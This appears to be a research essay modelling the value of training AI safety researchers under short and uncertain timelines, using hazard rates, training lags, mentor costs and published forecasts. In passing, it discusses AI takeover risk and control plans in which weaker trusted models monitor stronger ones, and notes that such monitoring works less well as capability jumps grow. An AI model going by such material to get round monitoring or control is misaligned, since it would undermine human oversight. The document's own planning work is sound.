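People who worry about AI catastrophe hold views close to both columns. Most of them still think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months, according to Mother Jones, which is nearer to h = 0.2. A rate of h = 0.5 gives a 43% chance that the deadline comes before 2028, which is within the 35–65% range Lifland and colleagues gave in November for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

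Raising the hazard rate from 0.2 to 0.5 removes 91% of the expected output of someone with a five-year lag, but it also removes 70% for someone with a one-year lag. Quick training improves a trainee's chance of finishing in time but does not lengthen the time she has afterwards. Pointing out that training is quick therefore works well against the claim that trainees will contribute nothing, but less well against the claim that a fellowship place is worth much less than it was when superintelligence seemed decades away, because that claim is true.

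Slower training can still be the better choice if it produces better researchers. To make up for the lost time, a researcher with a five-year lag has to be 2.2 times as productive as one with a one-year lag at h = 0.2, and 7.4 times as productive at h = 0.5. It's plausible that a doctorate doubles what some people can do, especially those who go on to start new lines of research, but a sevenfold gain for the typical student is much less plausible.

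Doctoral students publish before they graduate, so a five-year lag understates their output. Suppose a student does a third of a researcher's work from the start of her third year until she finishes. Her expected output rises from 1.8 to 2.3 researcher-years at h = 0.2, and from 0.16 to 0.35 at h = 0.5. At the higher rate, more than half of her expected output comes before she graduates. A student who takes that rate seriously should care a lot about whether her supervisor will let her work on safety straight away.

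### When training beats direct work

A mentor who trains someone gives up research of her own. Let m be the number of mentor-years needed for one additional researcher, and let q be the value of a year of the new researcher's work as a fraction of a year of the mentor's. Training beats direct work when

q × exp(-hL) / h > m.

The value of q depends on a trainee's topic as well as her talent. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, commissioned cost-effectiveness models of training programmes that count output in "quality-adjusted research years". The models weight each hour of research by the type of researcher, her ability and how relevant her topic is to safety. By that measure, a trainee half as able as her mentor would still have a q of 1 if her topic were twice as relevant. The unit leaves out people who reduce risk without doing research, such as politicians and lobbyists, so it suits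 technical fellowships better than governance ones.

The last section's estimates of m for a fellowship ranged from 0.03 to 0.6 mentor-years. If a senior researcher's year is worth three of a beginner's, as assumed there, q is one third. With a one-year lag, the trainee's expected output is then worth 1.4 mentor-years at h = 0.2 and 0.4 at h = 0.5. At h = 0.2, training passes the test even if it takes 0.6 mentor-years. At h = 0.5, it passes if it takes 0.03 mentor-years but fails if it takes 0.6.

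The condition also gives the median deadline below which training stops being worthwhile. For a fellowship, that is about 1.8 years away on the high estimate of mentors' time and about five months away on the low estimate. Taking the five-month figure literally would be a mistake, because a trainee with a one-year lag would then have less than a one-in-five chance of finishing in time.

A trainee has to produce more to justify the spending if the funder could have hired a researcher with the same money. Suppose $170,000 buys a year of research as good as the trainee's. The $98,000 to $650,000 estimated earlier for each additional researcher could then buy between 0.6 and 3.8 researcher-years. Adding the mentors' time, with each mentor-year counted as three of a beginner's, training uses up between about 0.7 and 5.6 researcher-years. The trainee's expected output is 4.1 researcher-years at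 h = 0.2 and 1.2 at h = 0.5, so training is worthwhile at both hazard rates if the low figure is right and at neither if the high one is. Someone deciding between those two rates would therefore gain more from finding out what a programme actually costs, and how many of its fellows would have entered the field anyway, than from a better forecast.

The high cost estimate is too large if existing researchers already have all the money they can use, because the main sacrifice is then the mentors' time. Both estimates are also based on another employer paying the trainee's salary once she starts work. If the same funder has to pay it, each year of her research costs about as much as a year of anyone else's, and training is worth funding only if there is a shortage of people to hire.

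### A fellowship and a doctorate under two forecasts

No published forecast uses a constant hazard rate, so the calculation is worth trying on real forecasts. In this example, a fellow and a doctoral student both start training in January 2027. The fellow begins useful work after one year and the student after five. The example ignores anything the student publishes before then.

Lifland and colleagues' November forecast, a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028, can serve as an example of a short timeline. If that arrival is the deadline, the fellow also has a 35–65% chance of finishing in time. The table assumes that the same yearly risk continues after 2027, which is an extrapolation from their forecast.

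Ord's forecast is an example of a broad one. In an interview with Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, he kept his median of 2038 and described transformative AI as the deadline for alignment, so his dates can be used as deadlines without conversion. He also said that he could not rule out transformative AI arriving within nine months. Under his forecast, the probability that it has not yet arrived is 90% after three years, 80% after five, 50% in 2038 and 10% after a hundred years. The table uses a constant risk of arrival between each pair of points and counts only the first 40 years after training begins.

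| Forecast | Fellow finishes in time | Fellow's expected researcher-years | Doctoral student finishes in time | Doctoral student's expected researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, at 35% before 2028 | 65% | 1.5 | 12% | 0.3 |
| Lifland and colleagues, at 65% before 2028 | 35% | 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Ord, in Forethought | 97% | 19 | 80% | 15 |

Under Ord's forecast, choosing the doctorate reduces the fellow's expected output by about a fifth, so it is worthwhile if it makes her about 1.2 times as productive. Under the November forecast, it has to make her at least 5.6 times as productive, and 67 times at the pessimistic end. The choice between these two kinds of training therefore depends heavily on whose forecast is right.

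The choice of forecaster matters for the fellowship too. Ord's 19 researcher-years are more than three times even the high cost of 5.6. The 1.5 researcher-years in the top row cover the low cost of 0.7 but not the high one, and the 0.3 in the middle row covers neither. If only mentors' time counts as a cost, though, a fellowship that needs little of it is worthwhile in every row. The gap between these forecasters is much wider than the gap between h = 0.2 and h = 0.5, and here it matters more than the uncertainty about costs.

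### Where the formula goes wrong

The constant hazard rate is the least realistic assumption. Even in Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026, whose timeline was short by most people's standards, the rate rises and then falls. His probabilities for each presidential term imply a rate of about 0.12 for the rest of the current term, 0.17 for the next and 0.11 for the one after. From 2037 until about 2051, the rate is only about 0.06. A trainee who is still able to contribute in the late 2030s would therefore probably have many years left.

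A constant rate that matches Kokotajlo's median of 2030 gives 5.3 researcher-years for a one-year lag and 2.8 for a five-year lag. Adding up his yearly probabilities up to 2051 gives about 6.9 and 4.2. The constant rate understates both values, but it understates the five-year one by a larger proportion because slow training depends more on the later years. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast much earlier, and the new one may put less probability on distant years. But the doctoral student's figures under the November forecast are probably too low for the same reason. thezvi, who thinks some people are overreacting to the recent evidence, would find it surprising but not shocking if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

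The formula also gives every year of work the same value. New researchers improve with experience, so a q of one third may be about right for someone who gets two years of work and far too low for someone who gets twenty. When the work is done may also matter. The Center for AI Safety's models discount research by 20% for each year it is delayed, on the grounds that young research fields grow quickly and early contributors have more influence on them. At that rate, one year of research today is worth six years of research eight years from now, roughly when an undergraduate halfway through her degree would finish a doctorate.

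A yearly discount of this kind can be added to the hazard rate, h. A discount of 20% a year is equivalent to raising h by 0.22. If h is 0.2 before the discount, the discount cuts the value of training from 4.1 researcher-years to 1.5 with a one-year lag, and from 1.8 to 0.3 with a five-year lag. The Center for AI Safety notes that shorter timelines would be a reason for a higher discount, so adding the hazard rate to a discount already raised for that reason would count the same risk twice. The Center also acknowledges that some people would want the opposite adjustment, because the most useful safety research may require studying more advanced models. If research became 20% more valuable each year, that would almost cancel a hazard rate of 0.2.

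The formula assumes that only the deadline ends a researcher's career. This makes no practical difference at h = 0.2, where the chance that the deadline is more than 40 years away is well under 0.1%. On Ord's forecast that chance is about 30%, so the calculation needs a cut-off to avoid counting research from long after the trainee would have retired. Researchers also leave the field for other reasons. If 5% of trained researchers left each year, their departures would remove about as much research as the risk of transformative AI does over the first five years of Ord's forecast. A funder who shares his view should therefore give as much weight to whether trainees stay in the field as to whether they finish training in time.

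Trained researchers may also train others, which the formula leaves out. Ord considers this kind of compounding one of the main attractions of slow projects. In 2009, he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. If each new safety researcher and the people she directly or indirectly trains form a group that grows by 10% a year, after accounting for time spent mentoring, then with a one-year lag the expected output doubles from 4.1 to 8.2 researcher-years at h = 0.2. At h = 0.5 it rises only from 1.2 to 1.5, because the deadline usually comes before the group has had time to grow.

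## Does not knowing the deadline favour training?

Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that not knowing the date doesn't entitle people to plan on whichever date suits them, as they sometimes do. He compares a government minister who plans this way to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. There is a better argument from not knowing the date, and one can prove it in a simple case.

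A trainee produces nothing during her training lag, then one researcher-year for every year until the deadline. Suppose the lag is three years. If the funder knows that the deadline is exactly three years away, training is worthless. If the deadline is instead equally likely to be one or five years away, the average is still three years, but the trainee produces either nothing or two researcher-years, for an average of one. Uncertainty helps here because an earlier deadline can't reduce her output below zero, while a later one adds two years of work.

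The same holds for any lag and any set of dates. Spreading the possible dates out around the same average can raise the trainee's expected output or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. (Mathematicians call a payoff of this shape convex, and the result is a case of Jensen's inequality.) The size of the gain is also easy to find. If T is the number of years to the deadline and L is the lag, then

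expected output = (average T − L) + average shortfall.

The shortfall is the number of years by which the deadline comes too early for her to finish training, or zero if she finishes in time. When the average deadline is later than the lag, the part in brackets is what she would produce if the deadline were certain to fall on the average date. Not knowing the date adds the average shortfall, which is small for a short lag and grows as the lag lengthens.

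| Training lag | Deadline certain, 5 years away | Constant hazard rate, average 5 years (h = 0.2) | Deadline certain, 2 years away | Constant hazard rate, average 2 years (h = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0 researcher-years | 4.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 5 years | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.16 |

If the deadline is five years away on average, not knowing exactly when it will come adds about 2% to the expected output of someone with a one-year lag. This adds little to the case for fellowships, which doesn't depend much on the uncertainty because most fellows would finish in time anyway, but the case for a doctorate depends on it almost entirely.

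The proof keeps the average date fixed, but forecasters usually quote medians. Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 had a median of 2030 but a long tail, so its average was well after 2030. Using his full distribution instead of "2030" spreads the dates and moves the average later, and both changes help the trainee. But spreading dates around the same median can hurt her. With a three-year lag, a deadline certain to be five years away gives two researcher-years. A 49% chance that the deadline is one year away and a 51% chance that it is five years away has the same median, but gives only about one researcher-year on average. Not knowing the date favours training only if the deadline might come later than expected as well as sooner.

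### When should training stop?

A funder who knew the deadline would train people for a while and then stop. Suppose each mentor-year spent on training yields g new researchers after a lag of L years, and that a year of their work is worth as much as a year of the mentor's. With R years left, a mentor-year of training produces g × (R − L) researcher-years, and a mentor-year of direct work produces one. Training is better until

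R = L + 1/g.

If each additional researcher takes half a mentor-year (g = 2) and the lag is one year, mentors should stop training a year and a half before the deadline and return to their own research. Half a mentor-year is near the high end of the range estimated earlier.

Under a constant hazard rate there is no such date. A mentor-year of training is then worth g × exp(-hL) / h researcher-years, whatever the calendar year. With the same g and L, and h = 0.5, that is 2.4 researcher-years. Training beats direct work this year, and will do so by the same margin next year if the deadline hasn't arrived. The average wait at this rate is two years. A funder who knew that the deadline was exactly two years away would stop training after six months, but one who knows only the hazard rate should continue.

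She will waste some of her money. Each cohort has a 39% chance of still being in training when the deadline arrives, and whichever turns out to be the last is certain to be. Funding that cohort will look like an obvious mistake in hindsight, but when she pays for it she can't tell it from the earlier ones.

The case for training can also be equally weak every year. If a new researcher's year is worth only a third of her mentor's, the 2.4 falls to 0.8, and direct work is always the better choice.

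The constant-rate rule treats g as fixed, so taken literally it gives the absurd result that every senior researcher should teach and none should do research for as long as training passes the test. In fact, g falls as more mentors turn to teaching, because the next trainee is likely to be weaker and additional supervision achieves less. At h = 0.5 and a one-year lag, training should expand until the last mentor-year yields about 0.8 new researchers. With a known deadline, that threshold rises as the date approaches. It is a third of a researcher with four years left, one with two years left and two with eighteen months left, and in the final year no number is enough.

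Actual hazard rates change as news arrives, so a funder should repeat the test before each cohort. With g = 2 and a one-year lag, training stops being worthwhile when h rises above about 0.85, a 57% chance of the deadline arriving within a year. Lifland and colleagues' November range of 35–65% includes that threshold. A mentor-year of training starting in January 2027 is worth about three researcher-years at the lower end of their range but about two-thirds of one at the upper end, in which case the mentor should do her own research instead.

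### When the hazard rate is unknown

A funder knows neither the date of the deadline nor the hazard rate. Suppose she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05. If she puts the average, 0.275, into the formula, she will get a much lower chance that the deadline still hasn't arrived by some distant date than her own beliefs imply.

| Years from now | Survival at h = 0.5 | Survival at h = 0.05 | Average of the two | Survival at the average rate, h = 0.275 |
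|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 95% | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 8% | 78% | 43% | 25% |
| 10 | 1% | 61% | 31% | 6% |

She should average the survival probabilities, because the true rate is one of the two and doesn't change. If five years pass without the deadline arriving, her probability that the low rate is the true one should rise from 50% to 90%, and the rate she expects from then on should fall from 0.275 to about 0.09.

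This result is much older than the debate about training. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used it to explain how people and animals treat delayed rewards in experiments. A reward that may disappear before it arrives is worth less the longer the wait, and if the hazard rate is known and constant, its value falls by the same proportion each year. Experimental subjects instead behave as if the hazard rate were lower for longer delays, which makes sense for someone who doesn't know the rate. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, sets out the formula. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with average k, then

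S(t) = 1 / (1 + kt),

and the expected rate after t years without the event is k / (1 + kt). Starting from 0.5, it halves after two years and is about 0.08 after ten.

Training has a much higher expected output if the rate is uncertain. With a known rate of 0.5 a year, expected output over 40 years is 1.2 researcher-years with a one-year lag and 0.16 with a five-year lag. If the rate instead follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.5, those figures rise to 5.3 and 3.6. Without the 40-year cut-off, the higher figures would be infinite, so a planner who uses Sozou's curve has to decide how long a research career lasts.

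An unknown rate also affects when a funder should start or stop training researchers. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that a person in Sozou's model should become more patient the longer the reward goes without disappearing. They count this against the model as an explanation of why people plan to do their taxes early and then put them off, since it predicts the opposite. For a funder, it means that a programme worth running today will be worth running by a wider margin next year if the deadline hasn't come, and a funder who rejects training today may have reason to start later.

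That conclusion holds only if she has no evidence besides the passing of time. If AI improves much faster than expected during a year, the hazard rate can rise even though the deadline didn't arrive. Many forecasters moved their dates earlier during 2026 for roughly that reason.

Economists have a similar result about interest rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asked how to value environmental projects whose effects last for centuries when future interest rates are unknown. He showed that one should average the discount factors, which give today's value of a future dollar, instead of the rates. The effective rate at each date is then a weighted average of the possible rates, and it falls over time towards the lowest possible rate because compounding shrinks the weight on the higher ones.

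Weitzman had centuries in mind, but for AI the same process could take only a few years. Its speed depends on the gap between the possible rates, which is a few percentage points for most interest rates but 45 points in the example above. In that example, the high hazard rate would have only about 1% of the weight ten years from now.

Over a 40-year period, a trainee with a one-year lag can expect 8.8 researcher-years if the rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05, compared with 2.8 at the average rate. For a five-year lag, the figures are 6.5 and 0.9. Nearly all of the expected output under uncertainty comes from the possibility that the rate is low. Even a 10% chance of the low rate raises expected output from 1.2 to 2.7 researcher-years with a one-year lag, and from 0.16 to 1.4 with a five-year lag. Someone who expects AI very soon but sees a 10% chance of being badly wrong should therefore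 value a doctorate about nine times as highly as someone who is certain, provided the 10% is a real estimate and not just a show of modesty.

Weitzman also assumed that a project's payoff is unrelated to which scenario occurs, which may not be true of training. If the hazard rate is low, many more people will have time to enter the field, so each may add less.

### Where the reply fails

Uncertainty about the deadline does not favour training if the deadline will almost certainly come before the training ends. A doctoral student who needs five years will not finish in time if the deadline is two and a half years away, or if it could fall at any time between one year and four. At the pessimistic end of the November forecast, the student had a 0.5% chance of finishing in time. Someone who holds that view can agree that nobody knows the date and still reject the doctorate.

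The reply can also fail if a later deadline stops adding value after some point. Suppose the lag is one year and the trainee contributes nothing after year four, perhaps because her funding ends or AI has taken over her kind of research. If the deadline is known to be four years away, she produces three researcher-years. If it is equally likely to be one or seven years away, the average is still four years, but she produces either nothing or three researcher-years. That averages 1.5, half the value of training her when the deadline is known. If she could keep contributing after year four, she would produce six researcher-years by year seven, and the average would still be three.

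Retirement is a distant cap of this kind. Trainees would face a much earlier one if human researchers soon stopped being useful, or if nobody would employ the trainees.

Even where the reply works, it may not be enough to justify training. In the example with a three-year lag, not knowing the deadline raised expected output from zero to one researcher-year, which refutes the strong claim. But if a training place costs as much as a year of direct work, the funder only breaks even, so settling the weak claim still requires comparing costs.

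### Which work should come first?

More than a decade before his essay on broad timelines, Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) which kinds of work are worth more when done early and which are worth more when done late. Direct work on a particular danger has a problem he called nearsightedness, in that a researcher who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may later find that it was the wrong problem, or that other people would have solved it anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

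Other work is more useful when done early. Changing a movement's direction helps more the sooner it happens. Education and training are useful for longer if they come at the start of a career, which is why people don't usually take a degree just before they retire. Recruiting people who will recruit others can grow exponentially for a time, and he thought an early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He was less sure about research that has to be done in a fixed order, because he couldn't tell how many years ahead it needs to start.

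Ord concluded that the field should spend the next decade mostly on setting its direction, improving its skills and growing, and leave more of the research on specific risks for later decades. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate for the arrival of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among those on a list of the top 100 AI researchers. Those dates were then 25 to 35 years away.

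The decade he had in mind ended in 2024. His median for transformative AI is now 2038, close to the date the experts gave in 2014, but that is now only about twelve years away. By his reasoning, the balance should have shifted somewhat towards direct work, even for someone who shares his current forecast. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now, because researchers can test safety methods on capable AI systems instead of guessing what such systems will be like.

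Training avoids much of the nearsightedness problem because a researcher can change topic. In 2014 Ord made a similar point about money, political influence and supporters of the cause, which people can direct at whatever turns out to matter. But training has this advantage only if trainees learn skills that stay useful. Ord noted in Forethought that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, it will be nine years after he wrote, and that nine years before he wrote there were no large language models. The longer a trainee's career turns out to be, the more out of date her knowledge of today's models will become.

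Readers of his 2014 essay, which the Global Priorities Project also shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought it undervalued early research. One replied that a movement must do real research to attract people who want to do it, because a group that only talks about research will attract people who like to talk. The reader also said that trying to solve a problem teaches things that planning does not, and that a movement may break up before the later work begins. These points also apply to mentored fellowships, which need mentors with active research that fellows can join.

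Another reader pointed out that not knowing the date could favour early research. AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50. If most safety research will be done after year 20, work done now makes up a larger share of the total in the 10-year case. Cotton-Barratt turned this idea into a model the following year in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015).

### Does ignorance favour preparing for an early deadline?

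Cotton-Barratt compared preparing for AI that arrives within 20 years with preparing for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. Many people will be able to work on the later danger, but only those already working can do anything about the early one. He argued that if the difficulty of the problem is very uncertain, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done, so the benefit of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to that total. If the later problem gets ten times as much work as the earlier one, an extra unit is a tenth as useful there.

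In the version of his model for direct work, the value of preparing for early AI relative to late AI is the product of three ratios: how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival, how relevant today's work is to the early case compared with the late one, and how much work the late case will receive compared with the early one. A second version covers work that leads to more work. It assumes that adding 1% to all the work done so far leaves the total 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so the comparison depends on how much work has already gone into each problem rather than on the size of the future field.

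He took his inputs from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI coming soon, relative to later | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to the soon case, relative to the later case | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work the later case will receive, relative to the soon case | 5 | 10 | 1.4–30 |
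| Work already done on the later case, relative to the soon case | 5 | 3 | 1–10 |

For direct work, multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. Preparing for early AI was therefore about three times as valuable as preparing for late AI, even though his colleagues thought late arrival was four or five times as likely. For work that leads to more work, the product is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so preparing for late AI was about 1.5 times as valuable.

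These numbers show how the argument works, but they are too uncertain to settle much. Combining the most extreme estimates for direct work gives values from about 0.1 to 150, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the answer. He thought the right answer was somewhere between the two versions.

Training is closer to the second version, since its purpose is to produce more work later. But that version has no training lag, so it counts growth in full however soon the deadline comes. Someone who starts a doctorate adds almost nothing if the deadline is two years away, so the second version overstates the value of slow training if the deadline comes early.

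Diminishing returns also weaken the argument from ignorance. In the earlier example, the trainee has a three-year lag and the deadline is either one year or five years away. She produces one researcher-year on average, the same as a year of direct work by someone already trained. Diminishing returns can be modelled by dividing the value of each researcher-year by all the work the field will have done by the deadline, measured in years of its present output. If the field has already done three such years, which is roughly in line with its recent growth, the total will be four at the early deadline and eight at the late one. The year of direct work is then worth the average of 1/4 and 1/8, or about 0.19. The trainee's two years are worth 2/8 in the late case and nothing in the early one, for an average of 0.125. Direct work is therefore worth one and a half times as much as training, and the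 gap widens if the field keeps growing.

Diminishing returns have a similar effect to the cap at year four, but a more gradual one. For a fellow with a one-year lag, replacing a certain deadline five years away with equal chances of one year and nine reduces her value from 0.5 to 0.33. Without diminishing returns, the change would make no difference. For a doctoral student with a five-year lag, the same change still raises her value from nothing to 0.17. Not knowing the deadline can therefore make a doctorate better than no doctorate, while making a fellowship less attractive than it would be with a known date.

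Cotton-Barratt and Ord also differ on which mistake people are likely to make. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that too few people were preparing for early AI, partly because people don't want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look wasted afterwards. By 2026 Ord thought that governments were still preparing too little for early AI, but that people already working on AI risk might have moved from hedging against it to betting on it. He wasn't sure, because nobody has a full record of what they work on. If he is right, the early case is less neglected within the field than it was in 2015, and the ratio of 10 in the table should now be smaller.

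### Why training can't wait

A funder who can't decide might prefer to wait a year and see whether the forecasts were right, but lost training time is hard to make up. If the deadline turns out to be distant, money can be invested and spent later with little harm, and direct research may even benefit from a later start because researchers will know more about the problem by then. But new researchers take time to train whenever they start, and a funder can't remove that lag later by spending more. A mentor who takes nobody this year also can't supervise twice as many people equally well next year.

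Suppose the funder in the opening example waits a year before paying for the trainee. If the deadline was one year away, it has arrived and the funder's money is useless. If it was five years away, the trainee starts a year late, finishes in year four and works for one year instead of two. Waiting therefore halves the trainee's expected output, from one researcher-year to half of one. Outside this example, a year's wait is unlikely to settle when the deadline is, since Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are almost upon us.

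This problem affects long research projects less, because an unfinished project can still be useful. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could give an incomplete research agenda to future AI researchers, who would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. On that view, a project that would take humans fifteen years may be worth starting even if they have only three. A student halfway through a doctorate can hand over any research they have done, but not their training.

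The order in which a mentor uses her time therefore matters. Suppose she has one year for training somebody and one for her own research. The trainee becomes useful two years after training starts, and the deadline is six years away. If the mentor trains first, the trainee works for four years and the mentor adds one, for a total of five researcher-years. If the mentor does her research first, the trainee works for only three years and the total is four.

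The reason to do the research first is that the deadline might arrive at the end of the first year. In that case, training first would produce no research, while research first would produce one researcher-year. If the deadline arrives at the later date, training first would produce one researcher-year more than research first. The mentor should therefore train first if she thinks the chance of the early deadline is below one half.

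## Does effort count for more if AI comes soon?

How much good a year of safety research does may depend on when AI comes. If it does the same good under either deadline, a mentor should train new researchers first when the early deadline is less than 50% likely. If it does three times as much good when AI comes early, she should train first only when the early deadline is less than 25% likely. A funder therefore needs to estimate how much good a year of research does in each scenario, as well as how likely each scenario is.

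### Why early arrival might give effort more leverage

One reason, as Cotton-Barratt argued, is that many more people will have time to work on a later danger, so each extra year of work adds less. His logarithmic model gives a rough estimate of how much less. Suppose again that the field has already done three years of work at its present output. If that output grows by 10% a year, the total by a deadline ten years away is 3.8 times the total by a deadline two years away, so an extra year of work is 3.8 times as useful in the early case. If output grows by 25% a year, it is 7.3 times as useful.

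Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the field's money and many of its people, at 10–25% a year. A footnote in the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, breaks this down into 10–20% a year for people and about 24% for money, excluding the money promised by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. AI safety seems to have grown faster, by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. Ten more years at that pace would raise the ratio to about 15.

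Superintelligence would probably also be more dangerous if it arrived early. If AI research becomes fully automated soon, AI is likely to improve very quickly afterwards, leaving people less time to react. Many plans for controlling advanced AI use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, and these plans work less well if each model is far more capable than the last.

But effort achieves most where the outcome could go either way, so a higher risk does not always make effort count for more. Someone who thinks early arrival is almost certain to end in catastrophe, whatever anyone does, should prepare for later arrival, when effort could still change the outcome. Someone who thinks the overall danger is small may instead choose to prepare for early arrival, since most of the remaining danger then probably comes from unusually early arrival. Today's methods may also be safer than whatever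 replaces them. Current models learn from human writing and so pick up a detailed understanding of human values, which a system trained only to win strategy games would lack.

A plan for 2028 can also be more specific than a plan for 2036. The leading companies and their methods will probably be much the same in 2028 as today, and many safety researchers already work at or with those companies. These researchers would have less influence over a government project, and even less over one in China.

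### Why later arrival might give it more

If superintelligence arrives later, the field will have more time to build up money, people and knowledge. Researchers have studied some of the dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power, in depth for only a few years. With another decade, they might find much better ways to prevent them. Many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. The US might also have a government more willing to regulate AI by then.

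The count of researcher-years already includes part of the benefit of a later deadline. If a later deadline lets a trainee work for eight years instead of none, giving those years more weight because the field has had time to grow would count the same benefit twice. The later scenario deserves extra weight only if each year of work does more good there, perhaps because researchers know better what to work on. For preventing an AI takeover, that advantage probably doesn't outweigh the effect of a more crowded field.

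### What is the future worth in each scenario?

Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better, but most discussions of leverage leave out how good that future would be. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor tried to estimate this in a Forethought note published in January 2026, for scenarios in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

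In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds the decisive system, and no binding international agreements cover it. By 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken those companies, and China has a substantial chance of leading. Institutions have also had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead.

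MacAskill and Taylor each gave four probabilities for each scenario, assuming no AI takeover. Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Good enough values would lead people to a nearly ideal future if they reflected on them well. Each probability is conditional on everything in the rows above it having gone well, so multiplying the four gives a value for the future, on a scale from 0 (an AI takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future).

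| Estimate | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a major war or pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values among those with power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure to reflect well or to bargain with people who disagree | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
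| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The future in the 2035 scenario is worth 1.29 times as much as in the 2027 scenario by Taylor's estimates, and 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's. Very fast progress makes it easier for a small group to seize power. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% in the 2027 scenario and 10% in the 2035 one. The value then falls by 2045, mainly because China is more likely to lead, and both Taylor and MacAskill think extreme concentration of power is more likely if China leads.

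They have little confidence in these results. They published the note as rough work to get feedback, and they call several of the inputs "illegible guesses". They had expected later arrival to come out best, and they say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first. They think the general point, that the value of the future belongs in the calculation, matters more than the numbers.

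Their caution is justified. The rows on concentration of power and other catastrophes make the 2035 scenario only 4–6% better than the 2027 one. Almost all the difference comes from the rows on values and reflection, which are the hardest to check against evidence. There also seems to be an arithmetic error, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. With that correction, the 2035 scenario is worth about 1.75 times as much as the 2045 one on her numbers, not 1.93 times.

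Even at face value, a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 is much smaller than the effect of crowding. Dividing the ratios of 3.8 and 7.3 by that factor still leaves the early scenario with about 2.5 to 5.7 times the leverage of the later one. This range leaves out every other difference between the scenarios, but it is useful for testing the case for training.

### Should researchers and funders plan for different dates?

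Suppose someone could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario. If the two scenarios are equally likely, they should prepare for 2027 only if they could reduce the risk in that scenario by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately could do so, and advises them to focus on short timelines.

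It advises funders to focus on scenarios in which AI arrives closer to 2035. If AI arrives in 2027, the field will be short of people rather than money, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars that quickly. A later arrival leaves time to start organisations, train researchers and perhaps pay for AI systems to do some of the research. People who work on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should focus on even later dates, because their work matters only if humans avoid an AI takeover, and they are more likely to avoid one if AI arrives later.

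This advice is awkward for training programmes, which need both money and experienced people. If every senior researcher switched to urgent work, funders preparing for 2035 would have nobody to supervise the trainees they paid for. Programmes could get around this by having fellows join their mentors' urgent projects. If AI comes later than expected, the fellows will have learned to do research and can move on to other problems. Recruiting school and college students fits the advice less well, because it helps mainly if AI comes later.

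Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wants most people to focus on short timelines. In a comment on Ord's essay on broad timelines, he agreed that forecasts should cover a wide range, but gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He gave the usual reasons why effort makes more difference if timelines are short, and added that people reason better about near and concrete problems.

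His longer forecast that spring, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, gave about a 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028. He had raised his estimate sharply after seeing AI systems complete software projects that would have taken people months or years. But he warned that his numbers were unstable, and said he had moved towards later dates in the previous week just from thinking a little more.

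If there is a 75% chance that full automation takes longer than two and a half years, the case for concentrating on that period depends heavily on effort counting for more if automation comes that soon. Greenblatt adds that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful on longer ones, while the reverse is less often true. That is plausible for research, since a method for monitoring today's models may still help with later ones. It is less plausible for a mentor's decision to stop teaching, because a trainee who starts two years late loses two years of work if full automation is far off.

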